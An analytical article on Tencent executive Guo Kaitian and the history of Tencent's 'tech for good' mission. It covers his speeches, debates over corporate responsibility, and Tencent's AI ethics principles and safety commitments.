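# Guo Kaitian and "tech for good" as Tencent's corporate mission

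## Who is Guo Kaitian, and how did "tech for good" become Tencent's mission?

"Tech for good" (科技向善) is half of the mission statement of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging apps WeChat and QQ. Tencent adopted the phrase on 11 November 2019, about two years after its in-house research institute took it up. Guo Kaitian, who goes by Leon Guo in English, was one of the executives who promoted it. He is a senior vice president and chairs the research institute and Tencent's charitable foundation.

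Tencent was founded in 1998 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2004. Its communication and social platforms have more than a billion users, and it also publishes games and sells advertising, cloud computing and financial technology services, according to its social value report for 2025, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*.

### Guo's career and posts

Guo took a bachelor's degree in law at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, later obtained the legal qualification, and joined Tencent in 2002. According to Tencent's profile of him, *GUO Kaitian (Leon Guo)*, he has overseen public policy, legal affairs, information security, marketing, public relations, administration, infrastructure projects and procurement since September 2007. Much of this work involves dealing with outsiders such as regulators, courts and the press, and none of it is product work.

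In the same profile, Tencent credits Guo with establishing the foundation and leading the formation of the research institute. But in *Our people*, its list of executives, Tencent names co-founder Chen Yidan (Charles Chen) as the foundation's founder and honorary chairman. Both descriptions can be true if Chen started the foundation and Guo did the work of setting it up. Tencent's short biographies also leave it unclear who did what on the slogan.

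The foundation registered in June 2007, the first set up by a Chinese internet company, and had given away 2.24 billion yuan by the end of 2018, according to Tencent's social responsibility report for 2018. That report also lists Guo as secretary of the company's Communist Party committee, above a statement about poverty relief. By May 2022 he was also chairing the organising committee of the China Internet Philanthropy Summit, as the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) reported in *中国互联网公益峰会组委会主席郭凯天* (2022).

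Guo most likely still held all three posts in late 2026. Tencent's list of executives included him as a senior vice president in August, and the profile that gives his two chairmanships was online in July. Neither page is dated, but no news of a change has turned up. It is unclear whether he is still Party secretary.

### What the phrase means

The first two of the four characters, 科技 (kējì), are the everyday word for science and technology. 向 (xiàng) means "toward", and 善 (shàn) means good in the moral sense, close to kindness or virtue. The phrase literally means "technology toward good", with technology as the grammatical subject and no mention of the people who direct it. Tencent's English announcement of the new mission, *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019), included people's role by calling technology a tool and its use for good "a conscious choice".

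善 is also the second character of 慈善 (císhàn), the ordinary word for charity, which may be one reason many people first took the slogan for a philanthropy programme. Zhou Yu, an editor at the Chinese technology news platform Huxiu, wrote that onlookers, including most people in the internet industry, first reacted this way. Zhou's article of 24 July 2019 is the fullest account of the slogan's early history. Jordan Schneider published an English translation, which he prepared with Jeffrey Ding, in *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*.

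The research institute and Tencent's senior executives mostly explained the slogan differently, as what Zhou calls self-examination. They said technology had raised the quality of life but also created new problems, such as information overload, online rumours, data security problems, software that charges loyal customers higher prices, and jobs lost to AI. On this reading, a technology company should fix the problems technology has caused and leave society's older problems to charity.

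The institute's definition allows both readings. Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* project page asks companies to unleash new technology for the benefit of most people, and also to take social responsibility in their products and services so that good use prevails over misuse. The page opens with a quote from Zhang Zhidong (Tony Zhang), another Tencent co-founder, who says tech for good "is product ability". Zhang presumably meant that companies have to do good through the way they design their products, and that later donations are no substitute.

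The relationship between tech for good and corporate social responsibility (CSR) was also unsettled. CSR usually means what a company does for society beyond meeting its legal duties and making a profit. Early in 2019 Zhou asked Jason Si (Si Xiao), the institute's dean, how the two were related. By June, when Si published an article in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, he no longer took care to separate the two, and treated tech for good as a responsibility that technology companies cannot shirk. He also argued that companies that look for new solutions to the problems of digital society, and keep creating value for users, will have an advantage in the next round of competition.

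The other half of the mission statement is 用户为本 (yònghù wéi běn), roughly "take users as the root". Tencent translates the full statement as "Value for Users, Tech for Good". In early English versions, the second half was "Tech for Social Good".

This line replaced both Tencent's vision, to become the most respected internet enterprise, and its mission, to improve the quality of human life through internet services. Tencent's 2018 report dates both to the company's founding in November 1998. Zhou ties the old mission to a restructuring in 2018 and says it lasted only half a year, which does not fit Tencent's timeline. Either way, the content changed. The old vision was about the company's reputation, and the old mission assumed that internet services make life better. The new slogan drops that assumption, since it implies that technology may not do good unless it is directed to.

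### From research project to mission statement

Tencent first used the slogan internally in 2017. Zhou gives that year, and the Tencent Research Institute's project page has "From 2017" under its title. Neither source gives a month or names the person who proposed the slogan.

The institute is Tencent's in-house body for policy and social research. Its work on tech for good included surveys, talks with influential people, an annual forum, case studies and an award. It first used the slogan publicly on 20 January 2018, at an event titled "Tech for Social Good: Overload". Zhang Zhidong, Tencent's former chief technology officer, spoke there. The theme already fit the reading of the slogan as self-examination, because services like Tencent's own help create overload.

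Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), Tencent's co-founder, chairman and chief executive, then wrote an article called "Tech for Social Good" for *The World in 2019*, a special issue of *The Economist*. Zhou found Ma's interpretation conservative because Ma was still talking only about charity.

Guo first appears in this history on 11 January 2019, when he gave a speech at the institute's second annual meeting, "Tech for Social Good: Relaunch". Zhou dates the slogan's wider exposure from this meeting. No text of the speech has turned up, so what Guo argued is unknown, but some of his later speeches on the duties of technology companies survive. Another senior executive, Zhang Xiaolong (Allen Zhang), who runs WeChat, had said publicly a little earlier that goodness is more important than intelligence.

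On 4 May 2019 Ma posted a news item on his WeChat feed with a note about Tencent's "new vision and mission". Zhou regards this as the real official announcement and the first time Ma approved the institute's efforts. Yet two days later, at the Digital China Summit, Ma said he hoped tech for good would become Tencent's vision and mission in future, according to Chen Chao's report for Huanqiu, *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* (2019). Ma's foreword to the 2018 social responsibility report has nearly the same wording, with the slogan as "part of" the vision and mission. The 4 May post therefore looks more like a declaration of intent than a final decision.

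The summit speech also shows how far Ma had moved since the *Economist* article. He told the audience that people should make good use of technology and avoid abusing it, and that technology should solve the problems its own development brings, which is almost word for word the institute's position.

The matter rested for some months until late July, when Zhou noticed that Tencent's website still showed the old vision and mission. Zhou complained that the company's public relations staff had never formally and fully explained the new one. Guo oversaw marketing and public relations, among other departments, so the complaint reached him at least indirectly.

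On 11 November 2019, its 21st anniversary, Tencent formally adopted "Value for Users, Tech for Good" as both its mission and its vision. It also announced four updated values: integrity, proactivity, collaboration and creativity. Tencent presented the changes as version 3.0 of its corporate culture and linked them to the strategy it had introduced on 30 September 2018, when it reorganised to sell digital services to other industries as well as to consumers.

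In the announcement, Tencent also traced the slogan back to before the institute existed. Its account began with the foundation in 2007, continued with the platform for donations and missing-person searches that the company launched after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, and ended with AI that helped find abducted children. By this account, tech for good started in the foundation that Guo had helped set up, a decade before anyone is known to have used the phrase at Tencent. The 2017 date has better support, and a company that changes its mission has an obvious reason to describe the new one as what it had been doing all along. The press took the continuity at face value. *Tencent Marks Anniversary by Touting Its Tech as Good for Society* (Ding, 2019), a short report for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, treated the announcement largely as a reaffirmation of existing commitments and placed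 it in a CSR strategy that had come to depend more on Tencent's technology.

### Who originated the slogan?

No available source names the person who coined the four characters. The closest to a claim of authorship is in *Jason Si*, a biography on the Chinese University of Hong Kong law faculty's website, which says Si "initiated the Tech for Social Good project". Such biographies usually come from their subject or the subject's employer, so this is not independent evidence, but it fits the other evidence. The speaker notes for Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* (2019) confirm that Si was already the institute's dean that year. Zhou went to him for an explanation, and he argued for the slogan in the Party press.

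Zhou also thinks Si's legal background largely determined the starting point of tech for good. Si has a doctorate in law and was chief editor of a series of translated books that included *Digital Justice*, by Ethan Katsh and Orna Rabinovich-Einy, on how to resolve the disputes that digital technology generates. In Zhou's account, tech for good began from the idea that technology companies cause new kinds of trouble that courts are too slow and expensive to handle, so the companies should build the remedies themselves. This is Zhou's reconstruction, and Si may have had other sources. The person who started the project also may not have named it, and the name could have come from Zhang, Guo or a junior researcher.

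Zhang's contribution is easier to establish, because he presented the idea in public a year before Guo did. He also had more standing within Tencent than the institute, which Zhou describes as relatively far from the company's centre and unable to represent it. Zhou writes that "Pony and Tony" make the decisions at Tencent, and the names must refer to Ma and, most likely, Zhang. On this account, the institute could not have turned the slogan into the mission without Ma's support. The sequence from his post in May to the announcement in November suggests that this support was decisive.

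Guo was the link between the institute and Tencent's top leadership. He had led the institute's formation and chaired it. He was also the executive in charge of public policy, and Si was director of public policy in 2019, so Si very probably worked under him, either directly or through another manager. The project almost certainly needed Guo's consent to run for two years. He also had professional reasons to like it. Zhou noticed a strong "government relations" tendency in the slogan from the beginning, and Schneider, in his introduction to the translation, connects Ma's interest in social responsibility with the government's freeze on approvals for making money from new games. As head of public policy, Guo would have felt that pressure early.

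Guo may well have carried the idea from the institute to Ma, but no document shows it. In the November announcement, Tencent credited its corporate culture to "all members of the Tencent family", from the founders to a staff of more than 40,000, and named no individual. Its profile of Guo lists the foundation and the institute among his achievements but does not mention the slogan, though the profile is only a few lines long, so the omission proves little. Zhou mentions him once, as a speaker in January 2019. It is unknown whether Guo proposed putting tech for good into the mission statement or only supported the change after Ma had decided on it.

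## What did Guo say technology companies owe society?

In his surviving texts, Guo mostly asked technology companies to use their tools to support charity and science. He said very little about the harm their own products do, and the only such harm he described at any length was bad design that keeps older people out of digital services. Most of the sharper self-criticism associated with "tech for good" came from his colleagues.

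The record consists of only two brief statements in Tencent's social responsibility report for 2018, a full speech from May 2022 and a short article from the same year. Guo has very probably spoken on the subject at other times. His talk at the research institute's meeting in January 2019 is the most likely to have dealt with the slogan directly, but it is known only from Zhou's mention of it in Schneider's translation.

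### Charity and self-examination

"Tech for good" can mean charity aimed at society's older problems or self-examination of the troubles technology has caused. A company doing charity can choose its causes, set its budget and leave its products as they are. Self-examination gives it less choice, because the work depends on what its products have done. Fixing the harm may also reduce revenue, since a feature that harms users can be the one that earns the money.

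Some cases fall under both readings. Poor eyesight is an old problem, but it only stops people from volunteering once the sign-up form moves to a screen with small type. Tencent also mixed the two readings. In its report for 2018, the company described tech for good as a way to set limits on innovation and its uses, which is self-examination. It illustrated the idea with voice features for blind QQ users and online vocational courses, along with a tool for checking rumours.

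### Guo's speeches and articles

Tencent introduced the topics of that report with quotations from executives, and Guo's appear under poverty relief and the environment. On poverty, he promised that the company would give poor areas fish and also teach them to fish. On the environment, he said digital technology could now do a great deal for sustainable development, and that Tencent was helping to digitise conservation. Both quotations fit the charity reading. The part on tech for good opens with a quotation from Pony Ma, who called for more ethical concern and more thinking ahead about risks. Staff may have assigned the topics by job title, so Guo's topics are weak evidence of what he cared about.

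Guo's speech of 20 May 2022 is much better evidence. He gave it online to charity workers and donors at the China Internet Philanthropy Summit, and Huanqiu published the full text. He did not use the phrase "tech for good" in the speech.

Guo started from the Communist Party's view that people's growing need for a better life conflicts with China's "unbalanced and inadequate" development. He compared charity to water, which flows to low places and fills them, and noted that 90% of the money charities raised on Tencent's donation platform in 2020 went to poverty relief and rural revitalisation. Rural charity, he said, had moved from handing out clothes and medicine to teaching and job training, and then to developing local leaders. He believed digital technology would give charity a new way to reach its goals.

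Guo then distinguished three levels of benefit. At the first, people use technology to help themselves. China has more than 27.8 million people with impaired hearing, he said, and many use hearing aids or implants that need regular, costly adjustment. They used to depend on others to make these adjustments, but a 30-megabyte app with AI now lets them do it themselves.

At the second level, technology supports people who help others. Tencent and the Communist Youth League in Shenzhen built a volunteering "mini-program", a small app that runs inside WeChat, for the city's more than 2.7 million volunteers. The older desktop version required more than a dozen entries in small type, and many willing people gave up at registration. The team simplified sign-up, adjusted the font size and reworked the photo-sharing function for older users. Guo concluded that people often want to help but find it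 too hard to get started. He said that putting a service online was not enough, and that services should go beyond being usable to being pleasant, and even become something people love to use.

At the third level, platforms connect many people who want to help, which lowers the cost of doing good and makes charity more effective. Guo's example was a project to map urban waste, run by the charity of the property developer Vanke. He also recalled the shared online document that people used to coordinate help during the 2021 floods in Henan, and urged charities to learn how to set one up before the next disaster. Guo therefore spent much of the speech on what charities should do and addressed the duties of technology companies only indirectly.

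Guo came closest to self-examination in the passage on older users. He recognised that a digital service can shut people out and expected the people who build it to fix that. But he did not say who had made the old desktop version, and he did not blame any Tencent product for excluding anyone. As one remedy, he praised a project that teaches older people digital skills mainly through online classes, which those who most need the lessons may be unable to join.

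The article from the same year, *Tencent's Senior VP on the "Human Tech Tree" and What it Means to Us* (2022), does use the slogan. Guo wrote it for the tenth anniversary of the WE Summit, Tencent's annual science event. Tencent was preparing the Human Tech Tree, a visual history of science drawn as branches that cross and share a root, with two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They were filtering key information from billions of papers and patents and using AI to help turn it into images. Tencent was also planning a science museum in Shenzhen.

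Guo used the phrase "tech for good" to explain why a company would do this. He argued that problems such as climate change need scientists, and said Tencent had supported them for a decade "as part of our commitment to creating tech for good". His examples were the summit and the Xplorer Prize, which funds younger researchers. He did not mention harm from any product. Here he used the slogan to mean supporting science and public education, which is even further from self-examination than the speech was.

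### Which social costs did Tencent's side name?

Guo's colleagues were more specific about what had gone wrong. Zhou compiled a long list of problems from the research institute's explanations and executives' speeches. In March 2019 Ma, then a delegate to the National People's Congress, submitted a proposal on technology ethics. According to Huanqiu (2019), he asked for basic rules on collecting and using data, and for action against data misuse and new crimes involving data and AI. Tencent's report for 2018 also listed the digital divide and children's compulsive gaming as problems.

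| Social cost | Where Tencent's side named it | Named by Guo in his surviving texts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information overload | Institute and executives, in Zhou's summary | No |
| Online rumours and false information | Zhou's summary; Tencent's 2018 report | No |
| Online abuse and crime | Zhou's summary; Ma, on crime only, in Huanqiu | No |
| Data misuse and privacy leaks | Ma; Tencent's 2018 report | No |
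| Price discrimination against loyal customers | Zhou's summary | No |
| Job losses from AI | Zhou's summary | No |
| Exclusion of people who struggle with digital services | Ma; Tencent's 2018 report | Yes, in the 2022 speech |
| Children's compulsive gaming | Tencent's 2018 report | No |

The company's interests and the user's mostly coincide on the only cost Guo named, because a form that more people can fill in brings more users. But ending price discrimination means giving up income.

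An executive would not normally bring up price discrimination at a philanthropy summit, though, and Guo may have covered several of these problems in January 2019. He also probably shared responsibility for a letter in Tencent's social responsibility report for 2020. Ma signed the letter with the company's president, Martin Lau, and its whole top management body, to which Guo presumably belonged as a senior vice president. The letter mentions user privacy and compulsive internet use among minors only as areas where Tencent had long protected people, and it contains no admission of fault.

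### The argument behind the speech

Guo never laid out a formal argument. The 2022 speech suggests one along these lines:

1. Development in China has left some people with too little, and charity exists to help close the gap.
2. Many people would help others, or manage on their own, if it were cheaper and easier.
3. Digital tools can make it cheaper and easier, as long as their designers think of the people who struggle with them.
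4. Whoever can build such tools at a reasonable cost ought to do so.
5. Therefore technology companies ought to build them, and to design them for the people they now shut out.

Guo supported the second and third premises with plausible examples, but he gave no figures for how many more people signed up after the Shenzhen redesign. He said that data could not capture this kind of background work.

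The fourth premise is not in the speech, but it is needed to conclude that anyone owes anything. Guo's colleagues offered two grounds for it. In the report for 2018, Tencent wrote that greater ability brings greater responsibility. The company also called poverty relief a way of giving back to society, and Ma credited its success to two decades of digitalisation. Zhou offered a third ground, that those who start the trouble should end it. He compared digital disputes to industrial pollution, which people took seriously only after it had built up for years.

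A company's obligations depend on which ground it accepts. Ability and gratitude support the charity reading, because a company can meet these obligations wherever it likes and can reasonably say at some point that it has given enough. Only responsibility for harm supports self-examination, because a factory that pays for a school still has to clean up the river it polluted. Guo's examples rest on ability, since they suggest that Tencent should use its tools because it has them. Tencent could accept this argument without changing a profitable product that does damage.

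### Who decides what is good?

One objection to any version of the slogan is that a company has no standing to decide what is good. Nobody elected Tencent's executives, and their shareholders have an interest in the answer. Zhou thought Tencent shared this concern, because its culture had always favoured neutrality and it did not want the burden of defining goodness. The problem is worse because data scientists are among those who would have to apply the standard, and most of them have not had enough ethical training, according to the research institute's *Tech for Good* page.

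Seng Yee Lau, the senior vice president then in charge of global branding, gave one reply in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to the marketing publication WARC, he traced tech for good to the idea that good comes from within the individual, not from government enforcement. This answer does not help much, because an executive's conscience does not give him authority over a billion users. WARC also noted that the Chinese authorities often demand that WeChat censor political posts, so the government already decides part of the question.

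A better reply is Ma's March 2019 proposal that regulators draw up ethical rules together with companies, academic bodies and the public. Tencent would then be one of several parties shaping the rules. But such rules take time, and until they exist the company still has to decide for itself.

Zhou's own solution was a procedure for settling disputes. He recounts that the online marketplace eBay at first left buyers and sellers to settle their own disputes. Within a year it hired one employee to handle them, and it later built a customer service centre. A platform that hears complaints and offers remedies does not need a theory of the good. This works for disputes between users, but if the complaint is about the platform itself, the company is judging its own case.

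Guo's speech probably implies the best reply, although he did not offer it as one. He took his general aim from the Party's official account of what Chinese society lacks, and picked examples that hardly anyone would dispute. No one needs special authority to make a form readable or a hearing aid easier to adjust. But this reply covers only cases where nobody loses. Adopting the Party's aim also shifts the question to what gives the Party its standing.

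### When users want what is bad for them

The other objection concerns the two halves of Tencent's mission statement, "Value for Users, Tech for Good." Tencent's current explanation is that user value guides everything it does and that it builds social responsibility into its products. It does not say whether user value means what users want or what is good for them.

Suppose someone opens a video feed for ten minutes before bed and stays for two hours. They chose to keep watching at every point, but the next morning they are tired and wish they had stopped. The feed provided a lot of value if value means giving people what they choose, but probably not if it means leaving them better off.

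If "tech for good" means charity, this feed is unobjectionable, and a company could even use it to run appeals for donations. Guo's advice to charities is also a poor guide to judging it. He wanted services to become so easy that people would love to use them, and the feed already meets that standard. Removing obstacles from the volunteer form helped people do something they had already decided to do, but the feed's lack of obstacles is the problem. In his article on the Human Tech Tree, Guo similarly promised that the museum would have games "to keep visitors engaged", which is harmless in a science museum but shouldn't be a general standard for products.

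The self-examination reading is stronger here. In 2020 several Tencent departments, including the research institute that Guo chairs, began to assess products for "digital responsibility" using four criteria: security, inclusion, wellbeing and friendliness. Guo's point about older people falls under inclusion. Wellbeing requires that a product not harm users' bodies or minds, and friendliness covers how easily people can start and stop using it. A feed that regularly keeps people from sleeping would fail. Yet of the six examples of responsible design in the 2020 report, two protect minors and none limits the time adults spend.

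Wellbeing can't be the only standard either. Zhou describes how AI programs signed up as players in the chess games on Tencent's QQ platform to practise. People on a winning streak kept meeting opponents who beat them within seconds, and eventually stopped playing. Some joked that Tencent had planted the programs to fight addiction, which the company denied. If the joke had been true, Tencent would have helped its users by deceiving them and spoiling their game. Most players would object to that even if playing less improved their sleep.

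A more promising answer is to let people decide at a calm moment and then help them keep to the decision. Tencent's foundation did something similar during its 2018 giving festival, when users had to confirm that they had read a summary of a project's disclosures before donating. The foundation deliberately slowed people down at a moment of impulse but left the choice to them. A video feed could let viewers set a limit in advance, then stop at that limit unless they chose to extend it. The company would not have to decide how much video is good for anyone, which would also answer much of the objection about standing.

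It would not help viewers who never set a limit, and the company would still choose the default. The incentives also differ, because the foundation lost little when a donor reconsidered, while a feed that sells advertising earns more the longer people watch. Guo chaired the foundation when it introduced the pause for donors, but in his surviving texts he does not discuss doing the same for a product that makes money from attention.

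## How was the slogan meant to guide AI?

Guo's colleagues did nearly all the visible work of applying "tech for good" to AI. In 2019 and 2020, Pony Ma, Seng Yee Lau and the research institute developed the slogan into four principles, and by 2026 Tencent had made "AI for good" (AI向善) a theme of its public reports. The principles rule out obvious abuse and give some guidance on how to build and test a system. They help much less when a profitable product has both good and bad uses. Tencent does not appear to have published a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

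### From a proposal to four principles

Ma's March 2019 proposal to the National People's Congress had the slogan in its title. Chen Chao summarised its three parts for Huanqiu. In the first, on institutions, Ma asked for ethical guidelines for particular new technologies, ethics reviews and self-regulatory bodies within industries, and a common global framework for AI. In the second, on law, he asked for safety standards for AI applications, as well as rules on data and crime. The third, on education, included a plan to teach digital literacy to the whole population.

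Ma did not name any use of AI that a company should refuse. He asked almost entirely for procedures and bodies that would work out the answers later. That was reasonable in 2019, when few people knew what AI products would look like, but it also meant Tencent could support the whole proposal without changing any of its products.

A few weeks later, Seng Yee Lau used the slogan in a speech at the AI Everything Summit in Dubai (30 April to 1 May), which China Daily printed as *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (2019). He said the world needed "Technology for Good" and "Responsible AI", not neutral technology, and that the important word in "artificial intelligence" was "artificial", because people have to reflect and intervene. He also warned that AI could widen the gap between those who have access to information and those who don't.

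Most of Seng Yee Lau's speech was about the benefits of technology. He mentioned online tutoring, with 40% of its students in smaller cities, and the digital repair of art in the Mogao Caves. He also described a greenhouse contest in which a team from Tencent's AI lab came second with its "AI cucumbers". He said Tencent had to ensure "algorithmic equality" in its products, but gave no example of an algorithm that had treated people unequally.

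*Tencent AI and ethics*, an April 2020 slide deck from Tencent Research Institute, presents four principles for AI, which should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The institute reads their acronym, ARCC, as "ark".

"Available" means that AI should reach as many people as possible and treat them fairly. The app for adjusting hearing aids and implants that Guo praised in 2022 is a good example. The institute includes unbiased data under this principle, so a diagnostic system trained only on scans from big-city hospitals would violate it if the system often missed disease in rural patients.

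"Reliable" covers safety, privacy, resistance to attack and rigorous testing. In Dubai, Seng Yee Lau said that Tencent's system for locating polyps in the bowel was 96.93% accurate. A good test would also show whether the remaining errors were missed polyps or false alarms, since a missed polyp can turn into cancer and a false alarm usually leads only to a second look.

The institute wanted AI to be "comprehensible," with explanations suited to the person who needs them. Someone refused a loan might get the main reasons, while an auditor might get much more detail. This does not require Tencent to publish its algorithms. The institute also said that people should be able to challenge decisions made with AI, and that victims of AI-caused harm should get a remedy.

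"Controllable" means that people stay in charge and take responsibility, that there are limits on where AI is used, and that its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. The institute also included precautions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

A July 2020 speech by Jason Si, which Tencent Research Institute (2020) published in English, includes a harder case for this last principle. During the pandemic, Tencent's image recognition helped residential communities flag cars with licence plates from Hubei, where the outbreak began, and find people not wearing masks. A white list exempted Hubei cars that had not been there recently. This is a small example of control, because it corrects a crude rule. But Si did not say when the monitoring should stop, and the principle calls for that kind of limit.

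### Deepfakes as a test case

Si gave that speech to launch Tencent's first comprehensive white paper on AI, *腾讯人工智能白皮书 2020*. In his foreword, he wrote that more applications would follow the belief in tech for good and develop in a more inclusive and responsible way. The white paper also covers "deep synthesis" (深度合成), Tencent's term for the technology behind deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people. Tencent wrote that entertainment and digital content had become the technology's main market.

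*The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* (Hao, 2020) reports that Tencent called deepfakes "not just about 'faking' and 'deceiving,' but a highly creative and groundbreaking technology". Tencent urged regulators to "be prudent" and not to clamp down on the benefits. The governance chapter's headings likewise recommend that lawmakers consider international competition and the technology's economic and social value, and let companies try things first.

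There is a decent case for this position. A ban on the technique would stop fraud, but also film dubbing, virtual presenters and synthetic voices for people who have lost their own. Fraud is illegal whatever the tool, and a rule written too early can easily target the wrong thing.

The argument against this is that deepfakes harm people who never agreed to take part, often before a court can act. Tencent also had a vested interest, as *Deepfakes for Good*, a commentary on the white paper, pointed out. On the day it released the white paper, the company announced an AI platform for entertainment and another for broadcasters (Tencent, 2020). By April 2023, its cloud business was selling deepfakes made from three minutes of video and 100 spoken sentences, at a price of 1,000 yuan (about $145), according to BeInCrypto's *Chinese Tech Giant Tencent to Offer Users Deepfakes* (2023).

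"Tech for good" is easy to apply to some uses of AI. Under Tencent Research Institute's definition, a shop owner who pays for a digital double to present products is putting the technology to good use, while a swindler who copies a doctor's face to sell fake medicine is misusing it.

But both of them could want the same Tencent tool. The slogan does not settle whether the company should check that the person in the video has agreed, whether it should label the result, or how much fraud would justify withdrawing the product. The four principles give somewhat more guidance. "Comprehensible" supports labeling the result, and "controllable" supports checking consent. "Substantially outweigh" sounds like a threshold, but someone has to estimate the benefits and risks, and in 2020 the institute did not say who. If Tencent makes the estimate, it will have exact sales figures but will learn of most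 frauds late or never.

The amount of recorded material needed is also weak protection. It makes a private person harder to copy, but hours of footage of any well-known doctor or actor are available online. Deng reported in *WeChat targets deepfake celebrity scams in latest crackdown* that WeChat later deleted 532 pieces of deepfake content and shut 209 accounts in a campaign against fake celebrity advertising. Nothing suggests that the scammers had used Tencent's own tool, but one division of the company was now selling deepfake technology while another had to deal with its misuse.

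The Chinese government eventually answered several of these questions. Its rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, require labels on content that could mislead the public, and consent from people whose faces or voices are edited. China Brief's *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics* describes Beijing's domestic regulation as strict. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, traces the rules to recommendations that an industry alliance made in 2019 and 2020. This resembles the process Ma had proposed, in which regulators and companies write rules together, and it produced something more definite than the slogan did.

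### "AI for good" in 2025 and 2026

According to the business school IMD, Tencent added more technical policies over the next few years, including a report on explainable AI in 2022 and a policy on AI data security in September 2023. The research institute then co-wrote a report on the security and ethics of large models with university researchers and the team behind Hunyuan, Tencent's main AI model. ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) discusses that report.

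In 2025 Ma gave a business reason for AI ethics. His foreword to Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2024* describes an upward spiral in which useful products spread new technology, and their wide use leads to more of it. Ma argued that this can continue only if people trust AI, so companies should put social value first. He repeated the four principles in slightly different words (可知、可用、可控、可信, or knowable, usable, controllable and trustworthy). He also listed "deviations" to correct: short-term hype, showing off technology without helping users, and applications that may worsen inequality.

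Ma is probably right that companies lose trust when users notice harm, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. That reason is weaker when users don't notice the harm or when it falls on someone else. A biased ranking can go undetected for years, and a person whose face appears in a fake advertisement may not be a customer of the company that made the tool.

In its next social value report, published in mid-2026, Tencent calls AI for good the "inevitable extension" (必然延伸) of tech for good. It describes AI for good as keeping people in view, aligning AI's abilities and values with human well-being, and using AI to help people. Ma wrote in the foreword that AI should have safety as its precondition (以安全为前提) and aim for wide access. The company also admits that AI is not good by nature and that developers bear the first responsibility.

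A safety precondition matters only if products that fail it are not released. Ma compared AI safety to the guardrails and signs on a road, which let people drive fast but do not close the road. In the same foreword, he looked forward to WeChat users "raising" vast numbers of AI agents with memory and personality. Such agents could pay the wrong person or become hard to give up, but Ma did not say what tests they would have to pass before release.

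One product in the report has a usable limit, specific enough to argue about. Tencent's family location service lets relatives follow each other on a map, see past routes and get an alert when someone leaves a set area. To prevent abuse, Tencent offers it only to people aged 22 or under, or 55 or over, and requires an identity card and a face scan. The age limits presumably stop a jealous husband from tracking his 40-year-old wife, but they do not protect a 20-year-old student from controlling parents.

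Martin Lau, Tencent's president, wrote a second foreword that is better than Ma's on who should decide. He argued that AI copies a badly defined problem very quickly once a platform uses it at scale. He wrote that AI can match resources to needs but cannot decide whose need matters more, so the people affected, specialists and the company should decide together. Otherwise the system may treat the most active voices as if they represented everyone. His three examples were digital education, online donations and earthquake warnings in schools. He did not discuss recommendation feeds or advertising systems, where the argument applies equally but sharing decisions would cost Tencent more.

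Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026) had already announced five new responsible AI principles that April, which Tencent publishes in English. One is that AI should serve humanity in line with tech for good. The other four commit the company to managing risks such as privacy breaches, unfair algorithms and misuse; setting "safety red lines" and responding to emergencies; telling users what AI can and cannot do; and working with others on standards.

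The red lines and the emergency response go beyond the 2020 slides, but the new list omits the right to challenge an AI decision, the remedy for victims and the requirement that benefits substantially outweigh risks. Tencent may have kept these in its internal rules. Even so, the 2020 version would be more useful to a user who wanted to hold the company to its public commitments.

The most recent statement came from Xi Dan, a senior vice president and the chief talent officer, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. Wei and Lu (2026) reported in *腾讯集团高级副总裁奚丹：头部企业要从AI受益者转为共建者* that Xi wanted leading companies to change from beneficiaries of AI into co-builders by carrying the main burden of investment in AI infrastructure and key technologies. Tencent would give priority to computing power and data centres. Xi also called people the measure of AI's development, as Ma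 had done in his foreword a few months before. The two-paragraph news report does not mention risk.

### What Guo has said about AI

Guo's only known remarks on AI are two passages from 2022, one on the hearing app and one on the Human Tech Tree. Both are about making something more widely available, the first of the four principles. He has no known statements on the other three principles, on deepfakes, on the phrase "AI for good" or on the dangers of advanced AI.

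Guo may have spoken about these subjects at events that left no public text. As chairman, he also had some responsibility for the institute's work, but its slides don't necessarily represent his own views. Si has been the institute's public voice on AI. He presented the white paper in 2020 and gave a keynote at the institute's forum with the University of Hong Kong in May 2026, according to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026).

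### Severe risks

Tencent's main operating company in Shenzhen is among the first 17 signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (December 2024). The signatories promised to appoint a leader for AI safety, have expert teams attack their models before release to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limits, and study risks from AI agents and robots. They also said they would keep AI "aligned with the principle of AI for good", a phrase that Tencent used but that was also common well beyond the company.

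The nearest international equivalent is the set of commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer found the two very similar, with the large difference that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines for severe risks and what a company does if a model reaches them. MLex (2025) reported that companies have to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and must not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below that threshold. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul. Others joined by February 2025, but Tencent does not appear to be among them.

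| | Which harm? | What threshold? | Who decides? | Who checks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Tech for good" | Misuse in general | None | Tencent | Nobody named |
| Tencent's responsible AI principles | Privacy, data security, unfair algorithms, misuse | "Red lines", not listed | Tencent | Nobody named |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 | Mainly data, infrastructure and model failures; also bias and loss of control | "Realistic" baselines | Each company | In-house experts; "all stakeholders" |
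| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks from the most advanced models | A point defined as intolerable | Each company | Anyone who reads the published framework |

Everyone at Tencent would agree that a model that helps an amateur make a dangerous virus is not tech for good. It is harder to decide how much help is too much, since a textbook also helps a little and the same knowledge is useful to vaccine researchers. If a company sets the limit before training a model, it can't easily move it when a launch date approaches. Tencent says it has red lines, so it may have done this internally, but no published list of them has turned up, nor has a separate framework for severe risks. Without either, outsiders can't tell whether a release crossed a line.

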